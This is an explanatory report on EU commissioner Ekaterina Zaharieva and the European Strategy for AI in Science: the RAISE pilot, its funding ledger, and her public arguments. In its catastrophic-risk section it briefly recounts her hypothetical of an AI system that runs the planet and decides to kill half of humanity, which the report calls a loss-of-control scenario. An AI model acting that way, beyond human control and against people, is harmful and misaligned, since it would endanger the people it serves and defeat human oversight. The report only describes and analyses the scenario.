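# Ekaterina Zaharieva and the European Strategy for AI in Science

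## Who is Ekaterina Zaharieva, and where did the strategy come from?

*A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (the Strategy) is the European Union's plan to help researchers in every discipline use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted it on 8 October 2025. Its centre is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual" institute without a building or laboratory of its own. The Commission wants to use RAISE to pool talent, computing power, data and research money. Ekaterina Zaharieva is the commissioner responsible for the Strategy.

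Zaharieva, born in 1975, is a Bulgarian lawyer and politician who has been the European commissioner for startups, research and innovation since 1 December 2024. According to her official European Commission profile, *Ekaterina Zaharieva*, she practised law for two years, spent six at Bulgaria's environment ministry, and later served as justice minister (2015–17) and foreign minister (2017–21). The centre-right GERB-SDS alliance nominated her as commissioner, and European Parliament committees approved her after a three-hour hearing on 5 November 2024, the Bulgarian news agency BTA reported. She has political oversight of the Commission's research and innovation department and of its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. She also oversees how the EU's research programmes spend their money, which is probably her greatest power as commissioner.

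### What a Commission plan can and cannot do

The Strategy is a Communication, a non-binding document in which the European Commission sets out what it intends to do. In the closing pages, the Commission invites the Parliament, national governments and others to endorse the plan and help deliver it, and promises a progress report by the end of 2027.

The Commission needs no one's endorsement to steer money it already manages. Most of that money is in Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research funding programme for 2021–27. Horizon Europe pays researchers through work programmes, which set out the calls for grant applications, their opening dates and their budgets. Laboratories can therefore start to benefit from a promise in the Strategy when it becomes a call in a work programme. By October 2025, only the 2026–27 work programme was still to come. Funding after that depends on the EU's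 next seven-year budget, for 2028–34 (officially the Multiannual Financial Framework), which includes Horizon Europe's successor. National governments have to agree on that budget unanimously and the Parliament has to consent, so the Commission could write only that it "will aim" to provide significant money for AI in science from 2028.

A larger limit on Zaharieva's influence is that about 90% of public research funding in the EU comes from national budgets. The Commission takes this figure from the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Zaharieva can ask governments to align their research spending with RAISE, but she can't make them do it.

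### From "CERN for AI" to a virtual institute

In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens write that AI researchers in Europe had been asking for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years. Both sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve countries founded by treaty in 1954. In these debates, it represents what European states can build when they share the cost.

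The proposal entered the Commission's own machinery in a rather different shape. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president, and Iliana Ivanova, Zaharieva's predecessor, had asked the Commission's seven chief scientific advisers how to speed up the responsible use of AI in research. The advisers answered in the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). They noted that the EU had no dedicated policy on the matter and recommended two new bodies:

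- A European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS) would give publicly employed researchers large-scale computing power, cloud services, curated datasets, access to specialists from other fields, and a unit for training and research standards.
- A European AI in Science Council would hand out grants, quickly enough to keep up with the field, and with an eye to researchers who had little experience of AI.

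The advisers called the institute a distributed "CERN for AI in research". They wanted it to serve scientists in any field, especially fields that use AI least, rather than pursue a single flagship goal as a particle physics laboratory might. They had found that many scholars, including top AI experts, barely knew how to access the tools and machines Europe already had. They also admitted that there was still no conclusive evidence of AI's effect on research productivity.

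The word "distributed" started an argument at once. On the day the advice came out, Holger Hoos of CAIRNE objected that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". Three of the advisers replied a few weeks later. Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024), in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, conceded that they had found no consensus among scientists on this point. They argued that a network would keep the new facilities open to every university and discipline, whereas one big site could draw the best people away from the places where they already worked. They also cited the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, whose reviewers had called its centralised governance "a hindrance". That example seems weaker than they made it. The reviewers' complaint, as the advisers quote it, was that the governing structure did not represent the whole research community,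 and a single laboratory could fix that by changing its board. The worry about draining universities is harder to answer. (The centralised option did not go away: Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, later published an institutional blueprint for a CERN for AI at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.)

On 18 July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as Commission president, took up the idea in her programme, *Europe's Choice*. Von der Leyen (2024) promised a "European AI Research Council" that would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She gave the promise only one sentence, and it's hard to tell what she had in mind. In EU usage a research council is a funding body. The existing European Research Council gives grants to scientists at their own universities and runs no laboratory, whereas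 CERN is a laboratory. The advisers had kept the institute and the grant-giver separate, but von der Leyen gave a funder's name to something she compared with a laboratory. European Interest (2024) reported that Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, was still pleased to see "this proposal gaining traction" and repeated the case for a distributed model.

The promise became Zaharieva's job on 17 September 2024. In her mission letter (European Commission, 2024), von der Leyen asked her to propose a strategy to increase scientists' use of AI and to "help set up" the AI Research Council. This was one of fifteen items in the letter, which did not repeat the earlier comparison with CERN. Von der Leyen probably chose the word "help" deliberately, since the letter also placed Zaharieva under the guidance of two executive vice-presidents, one of them responsible for technological sovereignty.

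Parliament then asked her what the new council would be. In *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, Zaharieva answered that it would pool resources, encourage public and private bodies to work together, and build the "critical mass" that European science needed. The European Research Council and the European Innovation Council, which backs startups, would continue alongside it. She promised extensive consultation. She did not mention a site, a treaty or a budget for the new body, and it seems likely that nobody in the Commission had decided on these yet.

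### One slogan, two projects

In February 2025, von der Leyen used the CERN comparison again, this time for AI Gigafactories. At an AI summit in Paris, she launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for the Gigafactories. These are very large computing sites, publicly and privately funded, for training the biggest AI models. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as the AI Factories, the service centres that the EU was already setting up around its public supercomputers. In the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), she describes this public-private partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI". In her summit speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that she wanted the Gigafactories to replicate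 CERN's success.

The same InvestAI announcement lists the AI Research Council as a separate item. So within seven months the Commission president had used CERN as the model for both a research body and a chain of computing sites focused on industrial applications.

Even people close to the original advice blurred the difference between the two projects. Hogan (2025), in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, quotes Nebojša Nakićenović, the advisers' deputy chair, who called the Gigafactory plan "consistent with" their 2024 recommendations. The plan is consistent with them on computing power, one of the five things EDIRAS was to provide, but much less so on the others, including datasets, training and help for disciplines that hardly use AI. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Hogan that the founders of CERN had wanted international collaboration in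 fundamental science and not just ever bigger facilities. Hoos and Irgens later accused the Commission of taking over a widely supported idea and changing its meaning. The Commission's own texts support them on the narrow point that one label covered two quite different projects.

### Consultation and adoption

On 10 April, the European Commission's *Researchers and innovators invited to shape Europe’s AI Strategy in Science* (2025) announced that the AI Research Council "will take the form of" RAISE, along with a call for evidence, which is an open invitation to comment, and a questionnaire for researchers. Zaharieva and an executive vice-president had met AI experts at a round table in December, so the Commission had not decided in isolation, but it invited public comment only after naming the new body. Much was still open, including who would govern RAISE and who would pay for it after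 2027.

Both consultations closed on 5 June. The call for evidence drew 166 responses, including 73 position papers, and almost 600 people filled in the questionnaire, according to a Commission official's slides (Gomez, in *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science*). CERN replied jointly with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the European Southern Observatory and the Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron research centre in Grenoble. Their reply, *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), defines the subject ambitiously, as methods that let computers generate hypotheses, run experiments and predict natural phenomena with little human involvement.

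While the consultation was still running, national governments gave their view through the Council of the EU, where their ministers meet. In *Towards an EU Strategy on Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), conclusions dated 23 May, ministers agreed with the advisers that the EU lacked a dedicated policy, and they wanted the Commission to develop a strategy in close cooperation with them. They only "took note" of the idea of an AI Research Council, which in this kind of text is a polite way of not endorsing it. By contrast, they "welcomed" a set of guidelines on generative AI in research. They told the Commission to work out the AI Research Council's mission and governance with member states, making the best use of existing structures.

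The Commission later cited these conclusions in the Strategy as a sign that it agreed with the member states on the importance of AI in science and on a common European approach. That's a fair reading, but the ministers had not agreed to the institute, and they control most of the money it is supposed to help align.

The old name had disappeared by the time the Strategy was adopted. The consultation's subtitle had been "paving the way for a European AI research council", and the Strategy's is "Paving the way for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE)". The Strategy does not mention CERN, and RAISE looks more like the advisers' network than a laboratory like CERN. It is spread across existing institutions and open to all disciplines, but it lacks the separate grant-giving council that the advisers had wanted alongside it. The Commission gave RAISE a second purpose, "science for AI",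 meaning research that improves AI itself.

The Commission adopted the Strategy together with the Apply AI Strategy. The European Commission's *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake* (2025) describes Apply AI as the plan for key industries and the public sector, and the Strategy as the plan for research. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches new strategies to lead in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists healthcare, energy, manufacturing and culture among the areas that Apply AI covers. It also lists funding for science, from €58 million for research and doctoral networks to €600 million for computing power. In practice the two plans overlap, since a new battery material may begin in a university laboratory and end in a factory. The Commission showcases advanced materials and biotechnology in the science plan because industry wants the results.

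### What the Commission thinks is wrong

The European Commission writes that the EU led in the number of scientific publications using AI until 2017, citing a working paper on trends in the use of AI in science. China and the United States have since overtaken it, and China is now first. The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the US and 15% for China, counting specialised AI chips as defined in a 2025 paper by Pilz and colleagues. The EU also has 3% of AI patents and 6% of what the Commission calls "AI players", according to a Joint Research Centre report that accompanied the Strategy.

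These numbers are stronger evidence that Europe is behind in AI than that its scientists are. Only the publication count directly measures AI in science, and Europe could have lost first place there even while its output kept growing. The computing figure covers total capacity, including chips in company data centres that scientists may not be able to use. Patents are a better measure of commercial invention than of whether scientists use machine learning.

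The Commission bases its claim that researchers in particular lack computing power mostly on its own consultations, in which scientists across member states reported trouble either getting enough of it or using it effectively. People with a complaint are more likely to answer such a questionnaire, so this is suggestive evidence at best. The responses also mix two problems with different remedies, since someone who doesn't know how to use a supercomputer needs training before a bigger machine. The advisers had found much the same in 2024.

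Based on this diagnosis, the Commission identifies three problems for the Strategy to solve. Resources and research efforts are scattered across countries and across institutions that don't coordinate. Researchers have poor access to computing power and data. When public computers fall short, they often turn to private providers and may become dependent on them. The Commission considers Europe a world leader in carefully curated scientific data, but incompatible formats, separate databases, privacy concerns and barriers to sharing keep scientists from making full use of it.

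The Commission's opening example of what AI can do for science is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two million researchers use it, and its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Commission stresses that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory supplied high-quality experimental data, but Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory of an American company, built the program.

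The remaining problem is competition for people. The Commission wants to train more scientists in AI, keep them in Europe and attract others from abroad. It says it also needs research engineers and data specialists, whose careers fit badly into the usual academic ladder. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors said more bluntly in 2024 that European science was suffering a brain drain.

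## What does the strategy commit the EU to do, and with what money?

The Commission answers these problems with 24 actions, listed in an annex to the Strategy. Fifteen were due in the last quarter of 2025, within twelve weeks of the Strategy's adoption. These deadlines were easier to meet than they sound. For example, to "fund doctoral networks" by the end of 2025, the Commission had to publish a call for applications, and universities then had until November 2026 to apply.

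### How RAISE is supposed to work

The European Commission expects the two aims of RAISE, AI in science and science for AI, to support each other. It cites Google DeepMind and a centre at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, as places that already combine them. The Commission contrasts RAISE with the US National AI Research Resource, which pools only data and computing power.

Each aim has its own kind of network. A Thematic Network of Excellence brings together leading laboratories that use AI in one scientific field. The European Network of Frontier AI Labs is for institutes that do research on AI itself. The Commission promises both long-term funding and access to EU computing power and datasets.

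The Commission wants a single consortium of AI laboratories to work as a distributed "European AI Institute". Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, an entry in a catalogue of EU digital funding, lists the grant at €17 million. Members must be established institutes with their own facilities and many AI research teams. They must write a five-year research agenda, run joint projects, and supervise doctoral students and postdocs together. The Commission funds the network under the Apply AI Strategy, and its digital department is one of the granting authorities. Zaharieva therefore shares control of RAISE with the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen.

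A small secretariat is supposed to coordinate the networks. The Commission pays for it with a €3 million "coordination and support action", a type of grant that covers networking and administration rather than research. The Commission also promises an academic advisory board and "an appropriate governance structure" in which national governments, companies and both research communities have a voice. It doesn't say who will run RAISE, or who will choose between networks that want the same computing time.

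During the pilot, RAISE consists of a few grants and a secretariat. Science|Business (2025) reported that Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, described the job as "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. The Commission wants RAISE to grow from 2028, when governments and companies would also contribute resources, but it gives no figure for that phase. It has also proposed a "moonshot" on next-generation AI for Horizon Europe's successor. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's AI in science unit, told the launch conference that the moonshot would go beyond large language models to "physics based, or science-based AI".

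### What a network would do for a laboratory

The Commission uses materials science to illustrate all this. It says that AI use in the field is growing by almost 50% a year.

In the Commission's example, a university group looking for a better battery material would share its measurements with other laboratories in a common format set by the Materials Commons, a planned digital infrastructure. The group could use a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data from the field, to predict which compounds are worth making. An automated laboratory could then make and test them, and the results would improve the shared data. Startups could develop the best findings into products.

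The Commission cites a 2024 article by Maqsood, Chen and Jacobsson to say that such a loop of AI and robotics could identify and validate new materials more than 1,000 times faster than conventional methods. Even if it does, finding a material is only one step towards a battery that a factory can make.

In its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 14. Horizontal Activities* (2025), adopted on 11 December 2025, the European Commission set aside €15 million for one materials network. The members have to agree on the field's main challenges and work on them together, publish datasets and models, develop benchmarks, and exchange staff. At least half of them need a record of developing AI tools for research. According to the slides *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, materials scientists should lead the network, not AI specialists. A second network, worth €12.8 million, covers agriculture and environmental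 pollution. The Commission excludes organisations established in China from these AI in science calls.

A laboratory outside the consortium would get much less. The members may pass on up to 15% of the grant to others, in amounts of no more than €60,000. For the materials network, that is up to €2.25 million, or 37 grants of the maximum size. Other laboratories could still benefit from summer schools, exchange visits and any data and models the network shares. This sharing probably matters most to the majority of Europe's materials scientists. Separate calls cover the automated laboratory and the foundation model in the Commission's example, which the network grant isn't meant to pay for.

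### Talent

The main new measure for people is €30 million for RAISE Doctoral Networks, in which several organisations train doctoral students together. The Commission copied the format from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's main scheme for research training and mobility. Students can come from any discipline, but they have to help develop a new AI method and use it to produce a result in their own field. Applying an existing tool is not enough, so the money will do little for a biologist who only wants to learn to use one.

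In an unusual procedure, universities apply to the ordinary Marie Skłodowska-Curie call and ask to be considered for RAISE as well. The Commission then takes the best RAISE candidates from the reserve list, which holds proposals that were good enough to fund but that the main call had no money left for, and experts check how well they fit the topic. Scottish Enterprise's *Calls calendar February 2026* (2026) lists the ordinary call at €593 million, so RAISE adds about 5%. Funding extra doctoral networks this way saves the Commission the expense of a separate competition. The very best AI proposals will probably win ordinary grants and not need RAISE money.

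The Commission makes RAISE a "focal point" of Choose Europe for Science, its existing campaign to bring scientists to the EU. The Commission's press release for the launch, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025), lists €75 million to train, retain and attract talent. That figure is the sum of the funding for the three networks and the doctoral training, so it includes no separate recruitment fund.

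The Commission also promises to update ResearchComp, its framework of the skills researchers need, and to add a self-assessment tool that covers AI. This could help universities design courses, though nobody has to use it. The 24 actions in the annex include neither the update nor any measure specifically for research engineers and data specialists, whose awkward career paths the Commission had named as part of the problem.

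### Computing power

To ease the shortage of computing power in the nearer term, the Commission is building AI Factories around new or upgraded supercomputers. These belong to EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and national governments buy such machines. The Commission expects the factories to more than triple the AI computing capacity that EuroHPC offers European users, including researchers. Factory staff also help users develop algorithms, test large models and adapt software to a supercomputer, which should benefit scientists who can get access to the machines but have trouble using them.

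EuroHPC has also introduced an access route for "AI for Science and for Collaborative EU Projects". Normally, a team that wins a research grant might have to pass another review to get computing time. On the new route, selected EU-funded projects skip that review and take priority over other requests. This helps teams with EU grants but not those without one, who could wait longer if a machine is busy.

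The planned AI Gigafactories would be much larger, and the Commission wants them to run scientific applications as well as the biggest AI models. The Commission plans to invest up to €600 million through Horizon Europe to secure "dedicated access" for scientists and startups. It does not say how much computing time this buys or how scientists and startups would share it, so it's impossible to judge whether research gets good value.

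### Data

The Commission plans to set up Data Labs inside the AI Factories. A Data Lab would link datasets from different sources and could clean them, convert them to standard formats, generate synthetic data, and help users comply with privacy law. Scientists could then use the adjacent supercomputer to work on the data.

Much of the scientific data would come through the European Open Science Cloud, an existing federation of research data repositories and services. Other data would come from the Common European Data Spaces, which the EU is creating for sectors such as health. The Commission specifically promises to "support the design" of the Data Labs in 2026 so that they suit scientists. It later added a RAISE call for a model Data Lab for science. The Israel Innovation Authority lists the call's deadline as 2 February 2027.

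Shared formats don't help if nobody has collected the data, so the Commission also wants the RAISE networks to identify important gaps in the data and fill them. This work seems underfunded, because the money has to come out of the same network grants that pay for research, fellowships and benchmarks. Finally, the Commission promises to collect evidence on whether scientists need better legal access to publicly funded results, but it doesn't commit to changing the law.

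### Automated laboratories and foundation models

The €32 million for laboratory automation pays for "closed-loop" experiments. An AI system plans an experiment, robots and instruments carry it out, and the system analyses the result and chooses the next experiment, with people supervising. The Commission wants to retrofit laboratories that already have advanced automation, and it prioritises software over equipment. It originally planned three projects of about €10 million each, starting with materials science, and one of €3 million on food. The money will therefore extend automation in a few well-equipped laboratories but won't bring robots to those that have none.

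According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, developers could train a scientific foundation model on data from one field and then fine-tune it through further training for many specific tasks. The Commission asked for models in materials science, climate change, environmental pollution or agriculture.

In the Strategy, the Commission presents the funding of foundation models as part of the RAISE pilot. But the call for that funding was part of the 2025 work programme, and according to Ideal-ist its deadline was 23 September 2025, fifteen days before the Commission adopted the Strategy. The €3 million for the secretariat came from the same round of calls. Both may serve RAISE well, but they were under way before the Strategy and would presumably have gone ahead without it.

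### The ledger

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Network, materials science | €15m | New call |
| Network, agriculture and pollution | €12.8m | New call |
| Network of AI laboratories | €17m | New call |
| Doctoral networks | €30m | New call |
| Automation, materials science | €29m | New call |
| Automation, food | €3m | New call |
| RAISE pilot as first adopted | €106.8m | Total of the six calls above |
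| Foundation models | €30m | Call closed before the Strategy |
| Secretariat | €3m | Call closed before the Strategy |
| Access to AI Gigafactories | up to €600m | Redirected within Horizon Europe |
| Doubling of yearly AI spending by 2028 | about €1.6bn a year extra | Intended |
| Part of that increase for AI in science | about €0.7bn a year extra | Intended |

"New" here means that the Commission created new calls. It funded the pilot from existing parts of Horizon Europe, those for digital technology and industry and for food and the environment. None of these sums increases the EU's current research budget.

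The published totals for the pilot differ. The Commission gave €108 million in the Strategy and €107 million at the launch four weeks later. Science|Business reported calls of €30 million for foundation models, €28 million for networks, €30 million for doctoral training and €32 million for automation, which add up to €120 million. That sum should exclude the foundation-model call, which came from the 2025 programme, and include the €17 million network of AI laboratories, which brings it to €107 million. The extra million in the Strategy is probably rounding or a late adjustment. The Commission's work programme also describes a package of "EUR 100 million for five new topics", but the budgets for those topics add up to €89.8 million.

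Ideal-ist's *Automated Scientific Discovery* now lists €26.5 million for automation in materials science, down from €29 million. If the other budgets stayed the same, the pilot totals about €104 million, plus whatever the Commission allocates to the new Data Lab call.

The €600 million for Gigafactories is more than five times the €108 million for the pilot. The Commission labels the Gigafactory money "RAISE pilot" in the annex but doesn't count it in the €108 million. Science|Business wrote that the Commission would "divert" the money from Horizon Europe, which is a fair description because it can't also pay for research grants, though researchers may get computing time in return.

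### How much is that?

Horizon Europe's 2026–27 work programme is worth €14 billion, according to HaDEA's *Horizon Europe work programme for 2026-2027* (2025), and the pilot is about 0.8% of that. The pilot is about 0.1% of Horizon Europe's full €93.5 billion, but that sum covers seven years and every kind of research.

The pilot is small compared with what the EU already spends on AI in science. The Commission put €1.6 billion into AI through the 2025 work programme, of which about €0.7 billion was for AI in science. Spread over two years, the pilot is worth about €53 million a year, or 8% of the latter amount. Without the network of AI laboratories, which is for research on AI itself rather than its use in science, the share is closer to 6%. European Research Council grants for AI in science came to around €450 million in 2023 alone. The Commission had also funded similar networks before,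 giving more than €100 million to nine Networks of Excellence in AI.

The pilot can test a way of working together, but it can't do much about Europe's overall shortage of resources. To address that, the Commission aims to double yearly spending by 2028, to about €3.2 billion for AI and €1.4 billion for AI in science. This would be a sharp change, since Horizon Europe spent €6.4 billion on AI in 2021–24, an average of €1.6 billion a year, and the 2025 figure is no higher than that average.

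The first figures for 2026–27 do not clearly show an increase either. *Horizontal Activities*, from the Horizon Europe Office in Ukraine, lists about €90 million for the joint AI in science call and at least €775 million for AI in science in the rest of the work programme. Together that is roughly €430 million a year, well below the €0.7 billion of 2025. This does not prove that spending is falling, because the two annual figures may use different definitions, the €775 million is a minimum, and it's unclear whether it includes the Gigafactory money. But it does suggest that most of the promised increase would have to come in 2028, the first year of an EU budget that the Commission cannot adopt alone.

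### "Will fund" and "will seek to"

Some of the Commission's commitments are firmer than others, though it lists them all under the words "The Commission will". Its promise that it "will fund" doctoral networks led to a call for proposals with a budget and a deadline. It also says it "will seek to double" spending, a promise it could keep by asking for the money and failing to get it. It is more cautious still about national research budgets, writing only that it and the member states "could seek to align" their funding.

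The aim of "over €3 billion" a year is a target for all Horizon Europe spending on AI, not RAISE's own budget. The two are easy to confuse because the Commission's launch press release lists the aim among the "key elements of RAISE", a few lines below the €600 million for computing.

The Commission plans to track scientific publications, important foundation models, datasets, skills and startups, and its progress report on the Strategy is due by the end of 2027. That will probably be too early to judge the most ambitious parts. Ideal-ist estimates that the winners of the materials automation call will sign their grants around October 2027, which would give them only a few weeks to work before the report is due. The deadline for doubling the money falls a year later.

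## How does Zaharieva argue for the strategy, and how are AI's risks treated?

With little new money to announce, Zaharieva has argued for the Strategy mostly by describing what AI could do for European science and the economy. When the European Commission opened its consultation on 10 April 2025, she said that researchers were already using AI to make "ground-breaking discoveries" and that Europe had to lead this change. She wanted a strategy that supports science "as the bedrock of our competitiveness", according to the Commission.

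On 8 October, the day the Strategy was adopted, Zaharieva called it "a decisive step to stay at the forefront" in a statement published by the Bulgarian news site Fakti. The word "stay" is too favourable, since China and the United States had already overtaken the EU in publications using AI.

When the Commission launched the RAISE pilot in Copenhagen in November, Zaharieva said RAISE would tackle "the most critical challenges of our era, in health, climate and beyond" and apply powerful AI models in fields from the life sciences to the humanities. EUbusiness reported that the Commission also hoped for better cancer treatments and better predictions of how earthquakes will behave.

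The pilot's calls fit this description rather poorly, because those tied to a particular field concern materials, food, farming and the environment, not medicine. A cancer researcher could still join a doctoral network or apply to other parts of Horizon Europe, but Zaharieva's leading example is mostly a hope for later phases of RAISE.

### Talent, and the companies that leave

At iN Sofia, a business conference in the Bulgarian capital on 31 October 2025, Zaharieva said, "The fiercest competition, the biggest battle is for talent," according to Economic.bg's *Zaharieva*, the organiser's own report of the event. She said Europe now competes more for skilled people than for finance. As evidence that Europe can win them, she cited a record 17,058 applications to a programme that pays young scientists' salaries, and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that attracts scientists from abroad.

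The applications suggest that more people want to work in Europe, but they don't show how many actually move there. If the budget doesn't grow too, more applications will mainly lead to more rejections. The applications also come from every discipline, so they provide little evidence about AI specialists.

In the same speech, she said that Europe had the finance, computing power, people and energy that AI needs. But the EU has under 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, so she may have meant potential rather than present capacity.

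She was similarly optimistic a year later in Dublin, where she gave a keynote at the International AI Summit in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU's AI talent grows quickly as Ireland climbs start-up rankings* (2026), which draws on a Commission release about the visit, says Europe has nearly 7,000 AI startups and three times as many AI professionals per head as China. But China has roughly three times the EU's population, so the two would have about the same number of AI professionals. The article adds that Europe's pool of tech talent is growing faster than America's, which is encouraging but doesn't show how far behind Europe started.

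The other half of her argument is about keeping companies in Europe. She told an audience at Forum Europa, a series of talks in Brussels, that Europe should become "a magnet for global talent" and "invest heavily in AI". According to Forum Europa's *The Commissioner for Innovation calls on the EU to "attract global talent" for AI*, she also said that when startups need to grow, "most of the time they have no choice but to leave Europe". She promised a new European fund to invest in technology companies. Forum Europa's *The EU wants to be the home of scientific freedom and innovation* also quotes her making a partly political appeal to scientists, who she said must be able to ask big questions "without being limited by anyone's agenda".

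By May 2026, she was putting more of the blame on customers. At a Politico event in Brussels, she said Europe creates more startups than the US, "but somehow we are risk averse to procure new technology" from them. Science|Business' *Zaharieva favours aspirational over hard targets for innovation procurement* (2026) reports that she nevertheless preferred aspirational targets for public buyers over binding ones.

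If she is right about why companies leave, the Strategy can do only a little to keep them. It offers startups access to computing power and points to the European Innovation Council, which invested more than €150 million in AI projects in 2024. Customers and large amounts of growth capital would have to come from her other projects, such as the new fund and a planned European Innovation Act. Without them, RAISE could help European scientists make discoveries that companies then develop outside Europe.

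### "Balanced legislation"

On 25 September 2025, two weeks before the Commission adopted the Strategy, Zaharieva spoke about AI at a forum in the European Parliament hosted by Emil Radev, a Bulgarian member from the GERB party. She described two extremes of opinion, support for the unrestricted adoption of AI and worry about its consequences, and said that "the challenge is to have balanced legislation" (BTA, *AI Must Serve Society, Says EU Commissioner Zaharieva*, 2025).

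These two opinions are compatible. Someone can worry a great deal about AI's consequences and still want moderate rules, or want strict rules for a few dangerous uses and almost none for the rest. Radev expressed both attitudes when he warned that AI could become a new Tower of Babel "with catastrophic consequences" but also said that technological development has no stop button.

At iN Sofia five weeks later, Zaharieva said that Europe could neither leave AI completely unregulated nor restrict it "to an extent that kills innovation". According to BTA's *EU Commissioner for Innovation Says AI Poses both Challenges and Opportunities* (2025), she wanted laws that encourage its development while ensuring "trust and protection for citizens". She also defended the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which places the strictest duties on the riskiest uses. Economic.bg reports her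 argument that 27 different national laws would have caused chaos for businesses. This is a good argument for having one law, but it applies equally to a strict law or a lax one.

She said at the same conference that the Commission was preparing a package to simplify digital rules, with a focus on AI. This became the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. The omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Simpler regulation was still one of Zaharieva's priorities that October, along with funding for growing companies, according to *EU innovation chief optimistic on Europe's ability to play central role* (The Irish Times, 2026).

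Her position has been fairly consistent, but "balance" is compatible with almost any rule. That position would be easier to assess if she had named a restriction she would keep even if it hindered innovation somewhat.

### Catastrophic risk

Zaharieva made her most striking statement about AI's dangers before she became a commissioner. In January 2021, as Bulgaria's foreign minister, she opened an online seminar on AI and the digital economy. In *We must use artificial intelligence for a more peaceful, humane and prosperous world* (Zaharieva, 2021), she quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI is "more dangerous than nuclear weapons", then asked her listeners to imagine a system that runs the whole planet automatically and one day decides to kill half of humanity because resources have run out.

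That is a loss-of-control scenario, in which an AI system pursues its task in a way that people can't stop. It isn't clear how seriously she meant it. She had just called the risks of new technologies "predominantly of ethical nature", and most of her examples involved people misusing them, such as criminals breaking into critical infrastructure and terrorists killing with drones. She then turned immediately to the strengths of Bulgaria's technology industry, without proposing any safeguard against loss of control.

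She has returned to the subject at least once as commissioner, in a short speech dated 25 September 2025 that the European Commission lists under the title *The limits of artificial intelligence and the risks of digital superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The speech was probably the one she gave at Radev's forum, although BTA mentions only her remarks on legislation, data, human judgment and Europe's prospects. She does not address loss of control in her reported remarks at the launches of the Strategy and RAISE, at iN Sofia and in Dublin.

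Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has been more direct about AI's risks. In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, she called for pacing the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). In her 2023 address, she quoted a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

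Zaharieva's priorities in Dublin a month later are compatible with von der Leyen's call, because a government can simplify the rules for a small company that sells crop-monitoring software and still want the largest developers to slow down. The Commission's funding is harder to reconcile with the call. The Commission says in the Strategy that it has committed €70 million to large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text and images, partly to support "the emergence of frontier AI". One of RAISE's two kinds of network is for "frontier AI labs".

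These sums are too small to change the pace of frontier development much. The Commission cites a 2024 Stanford brief concluding that no university can build a frontier system on a par with industry's. Any slowdown would have to apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, and a sceptic could add that it's easier to ask for one when you're behind. Still, the Commission hasn't explained how its aim of catching up at the frontier fits with its president's wish to slow frontier development.

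### What the Strategy provides, and whom it binds

The Commission says RAISE will support AI systems that are "ethical, explainable, transparent, accountable, reliable, safe, human-centric" and in line with human rights. The Strategy doesn't define a test for any of these qualities, and none of the pilot's six calls is specifically for safety research.

The strategy's main reason for addressing trust seems to be that distrust slows adoption. The European Commission cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 81% of researchers had concerns about AI models, such as their accuracy, ethics, security or lack of transparency, and 63% were concerned about the lack of guidelines. It also cites a Eurobarometer poll in which only 38% of Europeans trusted scientific discoveries made with AI. These are good reasons to make AI tools more reliable, but focusing on distrust as a barrier to adoption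 is less useful for addressing tools that researchers already trust and that are dangerous because they work.

The most practical measure is the *Living Guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, which the Commission wrote with national governments and research organisations. The Commission is worried that generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, could lead to fabricated citations, plagiarism and unverified passages in scientific papers. Under the guidelines, researchers remain responsible for what they publish and should disclose substantial use of AI, protect confidential material and avoid using generative AI for sensitive tasks such as peer review. The Commission updated the guidelines on the day it opened the 2025 consultation and promised in the Strategy to keep updating them. Another revision followed in October 2026.

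The guidelines are not binding, but a university or journal can adopt them as rules for the people who work or publish there. Frequent revision makes sense because the guidelines cover tools that change every few months, though it also makes them harder to turn into fixed rules.

The Commission also promises to ask the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, its independent advisory body, for an opinion on AI in science. Such opinions can influence later rules but are not binding.

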